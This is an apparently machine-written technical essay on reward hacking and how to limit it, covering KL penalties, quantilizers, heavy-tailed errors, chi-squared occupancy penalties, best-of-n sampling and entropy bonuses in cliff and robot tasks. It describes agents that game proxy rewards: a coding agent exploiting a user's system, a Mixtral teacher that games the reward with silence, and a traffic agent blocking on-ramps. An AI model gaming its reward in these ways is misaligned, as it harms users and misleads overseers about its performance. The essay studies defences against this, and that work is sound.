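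Regularisation does not remove the problem. Lukas and the other researchers consider a policy that maximises the learned return minus λ times a penalty, which can be any continuous, non-negative function of the policy. They prove that for every λ and every L below 1, a distribution is unsafe if it gives too little probability to a worst deterministic policy. The threshold depends on a constant that varies with the task, the penalty and λ. A KL penalty meets their conditions if the reference policy gives every action some probability.

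Suppose the coding agent's reference policy takes the exploit once in a million tasks and otherwise behaves much as before. If a learned reward gives the exploit 14.4 instead of its true reward of −10, the agent trained at τ = 1 takes it half the time, and its true return is about −4.7. The learned reward's average error under the reference policy is only 0.000024. At τ = 10, an erroneous reward of about 139 has the same effect, and the average error is still only 0.00015. As the exploit becomes rarer, the reward needed to produce this effect grows only logarithmically, while the exploit's weight in the average error shrinks in proportion to its probability.

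The theorem is consistent with the earlier bound because the two measure error differently. The bound uses the average of exp(overrating/c), so a rare but very large error counts heavily. For the learned reward that gives the exploit 14.4, the logarithm of this average is about 10.6 at c = 1, even though the plain average error is almost zero. A KL penalty protects against errors whose size grows more slowly than the logarithm of their rarity, but we can't conclude from a low training loss that a learned reward's errors are of this kind. For heavy-tailed errors, covered in the next section, the average of the exponentials can be infinite.

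Lukas notes that this is a worst-case analysis. A distribution counts as unsafe if even one bad reward function fits the data, however unlikely training is to produce it. Deep learning often does better than its worst case. It is still an open question how far such errors explain the failures developers see in practice.

Regularised policies also have a proven guarantee. If the data cover every state and action, and the reference policy is not already the best one for the true reward with the penalty included, then there is some level of average reward error below which training always gives lower regret than the reference policy. That level depends on the strength of the penalty. In the coding agent example, with the same proxy and the cautious reference policy, whose true return is 0.44, training at τ = 1 raises the true return to 0.51, while training at τ = 0.1 lowers it to 0.33.

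## What limits the damage when a rare action is badly overrated?

Only the exploit A causes large losses in the bug-fixing example, so the coding agent's true return depends mainly on how often it takes A. The reference policy affects that share at least as much as the temperature does. The table gives the true return of the best policy under a KL penalty:

| Temperature τ | Uniform reference | Cautious reference |
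|---|---|---|
| Reference policy itself | −3.0 | 0.44 |
| 1 | −3.9 | 0.51 |
| 0.3 | −5.2 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | −7.1 | 0.33 |
| 0.02 | −9.9 | −7.3 |

At τ = 1, the agent with the uniform reference is more random than the other agent, with an entropy of 1.05 against 0.71, but it takes the exploit 42% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the other. With the careless reference policy, which takes the exploit 49% of the time, the true return at τ = 1 is −6.7.

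With the cautious reference, the true return at first improves as the temperature falls, because probability moves from the weak repair to the sound one. It peaks near τ = 0.32 and drops below the reference policy's own 0.44 at about τ = 0.13. This decline can't be detected from the proxy return, which rises steadily from 0.67 at τ = 1 to 0.98 at τ = 0.02.

A KL penalty limits the exploit only indirectly. If R is the gap between the highest and lowest proxy rewards, the best policy makes no action more than exp(R/τ) times as likely as under the reference policy. Here R is 0.8, so the limit is about 2.2 at τ = 1 and about 3,000 at τ = 0.1.

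### Quantilizers

A quantilizer directly limits the damage from a rare action that is badly overrated. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it for cases where the designers' objective leaves out something they care about. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

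The designers choose a reference policy they trust and a fraction q. The quantilizer ranks the reference policy's actions by proxy reward, keeps the top-ranked actions that make up a fraction q of the probability, and draws one at random in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 1, it copies the reference policy. As q approaches zero, it approaches a greedy policy limited to actions the reference policy sometimes takes.

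The top half of the cautious reference policy's probability consists of A (1%) and B (49%), so a quantilizer with q = 0.5 takes A 2% of the time and B 98%:

| Fraction q | A (exploit) | B (sound) | C (weak) | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 49% | 50% | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 98% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0.91 | −0.19 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | −10 |

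The guarantee follows from one inequality. Keeping a fraction q of the probability and rescaling it to 1 multiplies each kept action's probability by at most 1/q. Let h(a) be the harm that the proxy ignores in action a, and suppose it is never negative. Then

Σ π_q(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ π0(a) h(a),

where π_q is the quantilizer. Its expected harm is at most 1/q times the reference policy's, however the harm is spread over the actions. The coding agent's proxy ignores a harm of 11 in A, so the reference policy's expected harm is 0.11. The bound is 0.22 at q = 0.5 and 1.1 at q = 0.1, and subtracting these from the proxy returns gives exactly the true returns in the table.

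A quantilizer with q = 0.5 does better than any KL-penalised policy in the first table. A KL-penalised policy favours A over B for A's extra 0.1 of proxy reward, while the quantilizer ignores differences in proxy reward within the top half. But the choice of q matters as much as that of temperature, and below a q of about 0.24 the quantilizer does worse than the reference policy.

The guarantee requires a random draw because a deterministic rule can put all its probability on an action that the reference policy rarely takes. Suppose the reference policy chooses equally among 1,000 answers, and one of them does 1,000 units of harm. Its expected harm is 1. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 draws from the best 100 answers, so its expected harm is at most 10. A rule that always picks the highest-scoring answer might pick the harmful one every time, for an expected harm of 1,000. *Embedded Agency* (2019)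 makes the same point with a heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick is probably safe, but careful selection by a flawed standard might find the rotten apple.

A deterministic policy can be safe if its action is common under the reference policy. "Always B" makes B only about twice as likely as before, and its true return is 0.9. For a language model, though, almost every complete answer has a tiny probability, so there is no useful bound on the damage from a rule that always gives one answer.

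The quantilizer has the highest proxy return of any policy that never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as the reference policy does, because it gives the best-rated actions as much probability as this cap allows. The bound limits average harm, so any single sampled action can still be the exploit. In a task with many steps, the designers must also apply q to whole courses of action, because an agent that quantilized each of ten steps with q = 0.5 could make a harmful sequence 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely as under the reference policy.

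Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses limiting how hard an agent optimises, on the view that finding a hack takes more optimisation than finding the intended behaviour. The researchers don't expect this to be worthwhile, because the limits would restrict all of the agent's planning. That objection is strongest when the best behaviour is rare under the reference policy. If only one answer in a million is a brilliant solution, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will give it at most one time in 100,000.

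### When imitation or plain optimisation is safer

The 1/q bound assumes that the proxy never underrates an action. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines what happens without this assumption. The true reward is the proxy reward plus an unknown part, and the designers know only that the unknown part averages at least −k under human demonstrations. In the coding example, k is 0.11. The best strategy then depends on how large the unknown part can be:

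- If it can't be above some number c, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. The guarantee is the quantilizer's proxy return minus k/q and minus c(1 − q)/q.
- If it can't be below −c but may be arbitrarily high, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or plain optimisation. Imitation guarantees the demonstrations' proxy return minus k, and optimisation guarantees the highest proxy reward minus c.
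- If it can be arbitrarily high or low, only imitation has any guarantee.

The guarantee weakens quickly when the proxy can underrate actions. With q = 0.5 and c = 1, the quantilizer's guaranteed return for the coding agent falls from 0.68 to −0.32, while imitation still guarantees 0.44. The proxy might underrate C, which the quantilizer never takes, so A and B could have more hidden harm while the average hidden harm under the demonstrations stayed the same. Plain optimisation is best when designers can rule out large errors. If they knew that the proxy overrated no action by more than 0.1, the greedy policy would guarantee a return of at least 0.9.

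Carey tested quantilizers in three altered control environments. Each quantilizer learned to imitate only the demonstrations with the highest proxy scores:

- In Mountain Car, the true reward is to reach the finish quickly, but the proxy rewards being far to the right. There were 901 demonstrations.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot should hop forwards without falling, but the proxy rewards leaning forwards. There were 3,835 demonstrations.
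- In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game score, and the true reward subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it scores indefinitely. There were 380 demonstrations.

In all three environments, an agent that optimised the proxy reached a high proxy score and a low true one. It stayed on the right-hand hill in Mountain Car, leaned until it fell over in Hopper, and trapped the ball in Video Pinball. The quantilizers did better than these agents in all three environments, but they did not always beat imitation. In Hopper, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than imitating all the demonstrations, but larger values of q gave little improvement. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

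These results don't match the theory well. Video Pinball is the only one of the three where the 1/q guarantee applies, because the hidden part of its reward is never positive, but quantilizing didn't help there. The best result came in Hopper, where the robot used the average of the movements its networks predicted instead of drawing its actions at random. The Hopper result therefore supports imitating the best demonstrations, but is little evidence about the value of a random draw.

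### Heavy-tailed errors

The exp(R/τ) limit on a KL-penalised policy no longer holds if the proxy reward has no upper bound. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can then fail completely, even when the policy stays close to its reference. The failure depends on the errors being heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

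Their construction takes the reference policy and raises the probability of a proxy reward above t to c/t, for some constant c. It scales down the probability of all other outcomes to make room. The rare outcomes add at least about c/t × t = c to the average proxy reward. The KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) × ln[(c/t) / P(reward above t under π0)].

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t rises while the gain stays at c or more. Since c can be any number, a policy can gain an arbitrarily large amount of proxy reward with almost no KL divergence.

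Suppose that under the reference policy, the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, so its average is 1.5. A policy that exceeds 1,000 in 1% of its answers, and otherwise matches the reference policy, has an average proxy reward of about 16.5 and a KL divergence of only 0.15. A policy that exceeds a million in one answer out of 100,000 has the same average and a divergence of about 0.0003. If the tail were exponential, with probability e⁻ᵗ, raising the average by 10 in this way would require a divergence of about 10, however large t was.

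If the true reward is light-tailed and the divergence from the reference policy is tiny, the agent's average true reward stays close to the reference policy's, even though its proxy return is enormous. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although their theorem shows only that the agent gains almost no true reward, not that it does harm.

The theorem also shows only that such policies exist. Training might instead raise both the reward and the divergence, and Kwa and colleagues think this is more likely under an ordinary penalty. They think failure is more likely under a fixed limit on divergence. Once the average reward is large, making the hacks more extreme raises that average without using more divergence, and the quality of ordinary answers matters little.

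If the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true return without limit. Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail without independence. In their example, the true reward is normally distributed around zero. The error averages zero at every level of true reward, but it varies widely when the true reward is between −1 and 1 and is absent otherwise. Selecting answers with higher and higher proxy rewards then mostly picks those with large errors, and their true reward approaches 1 (not 0, as Kwa and colleagues state) instead of growing without limit.

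To find out which case applies to language models, they tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and another, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each, and 16,000 answers from a chat model with Starling. The scores looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random sequences, which were ambiguous. They also searched for sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model would almost never write it. Using it in 1% of answers would add about 0.02 to the average reward and produce a KL divergence of 13.35.

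This is some evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, but the search covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and Kwa and colleagues measured rewards and inferred the tails of the errors from them. They also note that Gao and colleagues had earlier found true reward falling as optimisation continued, which would not happen if the errors were light-tailed and independent of the true reward. They suspect that the errors depend on the true reward, so that answers with large errors also tend to be bad.

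Developers can avoid the heavy-tail problem by limiting the reward to a fixed range. The coding agent's proxy never exceeds 1, so it can't have this problem. Its losses come from an extreme true reward that the proxy doesn't reflect. A limit can also introduce an error. For example, an agent that trades shares would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one if its reward were limited.

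### When the reference policy is a prediction

*Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where a trusted distribution comes from. For language models, the reference policy is usually a model trained to predict text that people wrote. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a policy can stay close to such a model without acting like the people who wrote the text.

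Suppose engineers never use the exploit, and choose B 49.5% of the time and C 50.5%. A model trained to imitate them on limited data might end up as the cautious reference policy, which gives the exploit a 1% probability because nothing in the data ruled it out. Training on their data reduces the divergence of the engineers from the model, which here is only 0.01. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the engineers, because it sometimes does something they never do. Two policies can therefore each have a small divergence from the same reference and still have a large divergence from each other.

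Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the people behave. Each extra bit in the shortest program for a hypothesis halves its initial weight, and the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule. For any hypothesis that fits the data so far, there is a second that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then predicts behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward. The second needs only Δ more bits, to describe the event, the reward function, the target return and a search for a policy that reaches it. Since the data so far fit both equally well, the second has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.

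When the event occurs, an agent can switch to the reward-seeking behaviour while adding at most Δ bits to its total divergence from the imitator. That is about 0.69Δ nats, the unit used so far. If Δ is 30, for example, a lifetime limit of 21 nats is enough to allow the switch, whether the agent goes on for a thousand steps or a million. The switch adds to the divergence only once, because afterwards the imitator predicts that the new behaviour will continue.

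More training data barely helps limit the damage. As the data grows, simple events that have never happened become harder to find, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Designers of self-driving cars face a similar problem when new road conditions keep appearing despite huge datasets.

They tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral, which has no explicit Bayesian machinery. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and an unmodified copy of Mixtral played the student. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive it sounded. The reference policy was also Mixtral, and they capped the agent's KL divergence from it at 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

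The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty student reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and short turns leave room for more turns. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent spent much of it in the first few turns establishing a pattern of mutual silence, after which Mixtral itself predicted that the silence would continue. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, it managed this less reliably.

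A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the original model would do in only about one in 22,000 (e¹⁰) conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. When conversations were longer but the total budget stayed the same, empty replies were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence over a conversation. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the original model's teaching over that of the 10-nat agents 84.7% of the time and over that of the 20-nat agents 88.7% of the time.

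The experiment is small. The researchers trained four agents with a KL budget of 10 nats, discarded one that had learned too little, and trained three with 20. The reward also gave the agents an obvious incentive to stay silent. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether reward-maximising behaviour is usually simple, which the theorem requires. The experiment does show that a predictive model can continue a strange but simple pattern while using very little more of its KL budget, which is what makes the budget last.

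A quantilizer has the same weakness if its trusted policy is a model trained to predict what people would do. The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the model's, but the model may do things that those people would not.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator as the reference policy. At each step, it gives an action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis gives it. If the engineers would never take the exploit under one plausible hypothesis, the imitator gives the exploit zero probability. When the probabilities sum to less than 1, the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, the true hypothesis stays among the plausible ones, so no action is more likely under this imitator than under the people. A KL budget relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as the same budget relative to the people.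 The agent needs less help over time, in the sense that the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a large model.

### Penalising states and rare actions more heavily

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) keeps the reference policy but changes how training measures distance from it. The paper assumes the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r over the states and actions the reference policy visits. In the coding example, r is only about 0.19 because the proxy overrates the exploit.

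Their measure of distance is the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(π ‖ π0) = Σ π(a)²/π0(a) − 1,

which they calculate on occupancy measures when the task has many steps. They prove that

(gain in true return)/σ ≥ (1/r) × [ (gain in proxy return)/σ̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²) ],

where the gains are relative to the reference policy, and σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under it.

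To see why, suppose both rewards are rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus an uncorrelated remainder with standard deviation √(1 − r²). Moving from the reference policy to π changes the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The remainder therefore accounts for at most √((1 − r²) χ²) of the proxy gain, and the rest is r times the gain in true reward.

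For the coding agent trained at τ = 1 from the cautious reference, the bound guarantees a true return of at least 0.48, and the actual return is 0.51. At τ = 0.1 it guarantees only 0.30, less than the reference policy's 0.44, so a designer who knew the correlation r would see that training might have made the agent worse. But r depends heavily on the exploit. A sample without the exploit would give r = 1, and the recommended penalty would then be zero because it is proportional to √(1 − r²).

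Chi-squared divergence penalises rare actions much more heavily than KL divergence does. When the coding agent takes the exploit 75% of the time, its KL divergence from the cautious reference is 3.1 and its chi-squared divergence is about 56. A chi-squared penalty also blocks the heavy-tail construction whenever the reward has a finite variance, because no policy can raise its expected reward above the reference's by more than σ̃√χ², where σ̃ is the reward's standard deviation under the reference. In the example with probabilities of 1/t³, the policy that scores above 1,000 in 1% of its answers has a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000.

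Basing the penalty on occupancy measures instead of action probabilities matters when small changes in behaviour accumulate. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference at every step takes similar actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on action probabilities can't, in general, guarantee any improvement in true return. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

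They tested the penalties in five environments. In traffic control, the proxy is average speed and the true reward is short commutes, and an agent without a penalty learned to block motorway on-ramps so that the other cars could go faster. In a pandemic simulator, the proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions. In the diabetes simulator, it gives priority to the cost of insulin. In a tomato-watering grid world, it also rewards the agent for standing where all the tomatoes look watered. In the language-model task, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward. The table gives the median true return over five runs:

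| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Tomato grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

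In every environment, at least one penalty prevented the collapse. The occupancy penalty made the largest difference in the diabetes simulator and the grid world. In the pandemic simulator, all the penalties left the agent far below what training on the true reward achieved. The language-model result is within the variation between runs, since the KL version had a standard deviation of 0.27. The table also shows each method at the penalty weight that gave the best true return, which designers normally can't observe. Chi-squared and occupancy penalties seemed to work over a wider range of weights, which partly answers this concern. Because nobody can calculate the occupancy divergence directly in large tasks, the method estimates it by training a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart.

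*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* extends this approach by training against the worst reward that has correlation r with the proxy. If G is the gain in proxy return divided by σ̃, the agent maximises

r G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²).

Subtracting G² gives a tighter bound. Laidlaw and colleagues' version counts all of the policy's movement as an opportunity for error, but part of that movement is along the proxy, and the correlation determines how much that part changes the true return. For the coding agent at τ = 1, the guaranteed true return rises from 0.48 to 0.51. This exactly matches the actual return because, with only three actions, the adversary has almost no choice of true reward. A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, so designers can see which features the worst case relies on.

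In tests on five environments, these methods had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and their average returns were higher and steadier over a wide range of correlations. The adversary is still limited only where the reference policy goes, and can make the reward arbitrarily bad everywhere else. The designers must also choose r.

According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), the KL penalty slows training, and the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo left it out for tasks with rule-based rewards. Ackermann and colleagues penalise the size of the training gradient instead. They argue that hacks tend to be sharp peaks in the proxy, where a small change in the answer changes the score a lot, and that keeping gradients small steers training towards flatter regions.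 In one run on school mathematics with a language model as judge, the gradient grew just as the model began to exploit the judge, and penalising the gradient prevented this. Their theory assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model's are discrete, and they acknowledge that the method does not protect against a flat region where the proxy is wrong.

### Choosing among several samples

Developers can also optimise without training by using best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. This can't make an answer more than n times as likely as before, so the expected harm is at most n times the reference policy's, the same bound as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling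 from the reference policy is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.6 at n = 100.

With the cautious reference policy, the coding agent's true return rises from 0.44 at n = 1 to 0.51 at n = 2, then falls to 0.43 at n = 4, −0.14 at n = 10 and −6.0 at n = 100. At n = 100, 63% of the groups contain at least one exploit, and best-of-n always picks an exploit from those groups.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimates the item's value. They present a theorem that, as n increases, the true return either rises steadily, falls steadily, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises.

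They state this result for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and for the top 0.01%, and 0 for the rest. The true return is then 0.40 at n = 1, 0.60 at n = 3 and 0.01 at n = 100, and it approaches 1 for very large n, so it changes direction twice. The result does hold if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, as it does for the coding agent.

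Soft best-of-n picks randomly among the n answers, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is the proxy reward and τ is the temperature. A high temperature gives the reference policy, and a low one gives ordinary best-of-n. As n grows at a fixed temperature, the result approaches the best policy under a KL penalty. For the coding agent with n = 100 and τ = 0.3, soft best-of-n picks the exploit about 2.5% of the time, compared with 63% for ordinary best-of-n, and the true return is about 0.56 instead of −6.0. It picks the exploit less often because, when one appears among the 100 answers, about 49 of the others are sound repairs that score almost as well.

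Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, analyse how smoothing limits the divergence. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, their formula for the method implies that no answer becomes more than

n / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−1/τ))

times as likely as under the reference policy. With n = 100 and τ = 1 this is about 2.7, compared with 100 for ordinary best-of-n.

They also tested the method on a language model with 1 billion parameters, using prompts designed to draw out harmful answers and another language model's judgement as the true reward. With a weak reward model as the proxy, ordinary best-of-n became less harmless when n was large, and smoothing reduced the decline. The differences were small, with normalised scores between about 0.48 and 0.52. When the proxy has no errors, smoothing only lowers the reward, and their regret bound is better for ordinary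 best-of-n.

Khalaf and colleagues offer two ways to choose the settings. Best-of-Poisson draws n at random, as 1 plus a Poisson-distributed number, which leaves one setting to tune. When proxy scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 higher than that of the best KL-penalised policy with the same reward. HedgeTune looks for the setting at which the true return peaks. It needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores, so it can't locate the peak for the coding agent unless the sample includes the exploit.

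Designers can also change the reference policy. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, adjust the reference model's temperature when sampling to reduce reward hacking. If the designers square the cautious reference policy's probabilities and rescale them, the exploit's share falls from 1% to 0.02%. At τ = 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty then has a true return of 0.89 instead of 0.33. With the careless reference policy, squaring makes the sound repair the rare action.

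## Is it safer to act at random or to take the most likely action?

Designers choose separately how random the agent is while it learns and whether the finished agent samples its actions or always takes the most likely one. Q-learning agents, for example, often learn with ε-greedy noise and then run without it, as *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) notes. An agent can learn to avoid danger by acting randomly during training, but if it keeps acting randomly afterwards, it can end up back in danger.

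### Learning at the edge of a cliff

In Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's cliff-walking task, an agent crosses a grid from one bottom corner to the other, with a cliff ten cells long between them. Each move gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The shortest path runs along the cliff's edge and takes 13 moves. A path along the top row takes 17.

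Suppose the agent explores with ε = 0.1, so that it steps in each wrong direction 2.5% of the time. On the edge path, it has a roughly 22% chance of falling during a crossing. This lowers its score by about 22 points on average, far more than the top path's four extra moves would.

Q-learning does not account for this risk. It values each action as if the agent will act optimally afterwards, so the agent learns the path along the edge and keeps falling off during training. Sarsa instead uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, including exploratory missteps, so the agent learns a longer path away from the edge and gets more reward during training.

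According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Sarsa converges to the values of the ε-greedy policy, and to the optimal values only if exploration fades out. Sarsa therefore avoids the edge only while the agent explores. If the designers will turn exploration off and nothing else can push the agent over the edge, the edge path is better.

A soft update can also make an agent cautious. In *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015) tested G-learning, an early relative of soft Q-learning, and found that it avoided the cliff even better than a version of Sarsa.

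All these agents learn that falling is bad because the reward includes the 100-point penalty. If the designers left it out, so that an agent that fell lost only its progress, the expected loss on the edge path would be about two moves, and the detour along the top row would no longer be worth taking.

### Keeping safe actions available

Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) explain in *Viability of Future Actions* why an entropy bonus has a similar effect, and why the effect remains after the designers remove the randomness. They study whether an agent avoids a set of failure states when its actions are disturbed, not whether its return holds up under changed rewards or dynamics.

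An action is viable if the agent can still avoid failure forever after taking it. In a state with n viable actions, a policy that takes only those actions has an entropy of at most ln n. In one version of the cliff task, an agent in the open has four viable moves, so its entropy can reach about 1.39. In a cell above the cliff it has only three, which lowers the maximum to about 1.10. At a temperature of 1, the agent therefore gives up as much as 0.29 of entropy bonus on each step it spends above the cliff.

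Because the cells beside the cliff are worth less, the agent tends not to move towards them. This lowers the entropy available one cell further away, so the effect spreads outwards. The most likely path bends away from the cliff, and bends further as the temperature rises.

Massiani and colleagues measure a policy's robustness by its discounted total entropy. Counting the safe actions in each state it visits would not work, because most of those actions might lead to states with only one safe way out. They prove that as the temperature rises, their measure never falls and the policy approaches the one that maximises entropy alone. They use experiments, not a proof, to support the claim that a higher score means better resistance to noise.

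### How large a penalty has to be

The argument so far assumes that the agent can't take unviable actions. Designers usually don't know which actions those are, so they subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent enters a failure state. A large enough finite penalty gives exactly the same policies as ruling out the unviable actions, but only if there is no entropy bonus. With a bonus, the policy is a softmax, which gives every action some probability, including the unviable ones, however large the finite penalty is.

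Massiani and colleagues prove that, for any temperature and any δ above 0, every sufficiently large penalty keeps the probability of each unviable action at or below δ in any state where failure is still avoidable. A large enough penalty also brings the policy as close as desired to the one restricted to viable actions. The proof works because a growing penalty lowers the values of unviable actions without limit, while the values of viable actions stay above a fixed bound.

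The policy's most likely action is therefore safe once the penalty is large enough. With four actions, the most likely one has a probability of at least 25%, so it is safe whenever δ is below 25%. This is a weak requirement, since an agent that samples from the same policy might still step off the cliff almost a quarter of the time.

A fixed penalty also has less effect as the temperature rises. Suppose two moves are equally good except that one incurs a penalty of 10. The penalised move is about 0.00005 times as likely as the other at τ = 1, and 0.37 times as likely at τ = 10. In the cliff experiments, raising the temperature at a fixed penalty made the policy less safe, and eventually made even its mode unsafe. Designers who want more entropy therefore also have to raise the penalty.

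A delay before failure also weakens the penalty. If an agent makes a fatal mistake 50 steps before it fails, a discount factor of 0.95 makes the penalty about 13 times smaller at the time of the mistake. Massiani and colleagues suggest applying the penalty earlier where possible, since very large penalties can make training with neural networks unstable.

A penalty that is too small is also a reward error. In the cliff task, an agent that falls stays in the cliff and no longer loses 1 reward per move. Without an entropy bonus, an agent beside the cliff and four moves from the target will jump if the penalty for falling is below about 2.7, which is the discounted reward it would otherwise lose on the three later moves. An entropy bonus doesn't correct this, because an agent in the cliff still has four actions and collects the full bonus.

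An entropy bonus can protect against an unpenalised danger if the danger takes away the agent's options. If falling ended the episode, an agent that fell would lose up to 27.7 in future entropy bonuses at τ = 1 and γ = 0.95. This gives the agent a reason to avoid damaging itself, but no reason to avoid damaging things it doesn't need. The coding agent, for example, has the same three actions on the next task whether or not it has just damaged the user's system.

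### The pendulum and the hopper

Massiani and colleagues then tested two simulated robots trained with soft actor-critic. A pendulum started upright and received more reward the closer it leaned to 40 degrees, where its motor was too weak to hold it. It lost 90 points if it fell past 90 degrees. A one-legged hopper received reward for staying upright and moving forwards, and lost several hundred points if it fell.

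Both robots trained without disturbances. The researchers then ran the mode of each policy and added random noise to every action, up to a maximum size. The pendulum's own actions ranged from −2 to 2 and the hopper's from −1 to 1. The table shows how often the robots avoided failure, averaged over 25 training runs with 100 test episodes each:

| Training temperature | Pendulum, noise up to 1.0 | Pendulum, noise up to 1.6 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise up to 0.5 | Hopper, noise up to 0.8 |
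|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 92% | 100% | 54% | 23% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 92% | 58% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 92% | 89% | 83% | 60% |

The improvement for the pendulum is large and consistent. The hopper's results vary widely between training runs, with standard deviations of around 0.4 in many of the noisy tests.

The more robust policies did the intended tasks less well. At higher temperatures, the pendulum stayed closer to upright and further from its target angle, and the hopper took smaller, slower hops. In some high-temperature runs the hopper stood still instead of hopping as its designers had wanted, and collected only the reward for staying upright. In the cliff task, an agent that started on the left and maximised only entropy headed for the top-left corner instead of the target.

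If robustness matters, Massiani and colleagues advise against the common practice of lowering the temperature during training. All the robot tests used the policy's most likely action, so they support training with an entropy term and then acting deterministically. They do not show that a robot would be safer if it sampled its actions.

### Small risks add up

An agent that samples from a softmax policy will eventually take every action the policy allows. If it takes a harmful action with probability p on each of n independent decisions, the chance that it does so at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

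The coding agent trained at τ = 1 from the cautious reference policy takes the exploit A in 1.5% of tasks. The chance of at least one exploit is about 14% over 10 tasks and 77% over 100. Always taking the same policy's most likely action, the sound repair B, avoids the exploit and gives a true return of 0.9, compared with 0.51 for sampling.

A stronger KL penalty can't remove the risk. To keep the chance of at least one exploit in 100 tasks below 1%, the agent would have to choose A less than about 0.01% of the time. But A has the highest proxy reward, so the trained agent chooses it at least as often as the reference policy, which chooses it 1% of the time.

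Taking the mode works here only because the exploit is not the most likely action. The next table compares the two ways of acting at several training temperatures:

| Temperature τ | Share of A when sampling | True return when sampling | Mode | True return of the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.51 | B | 0.9 |
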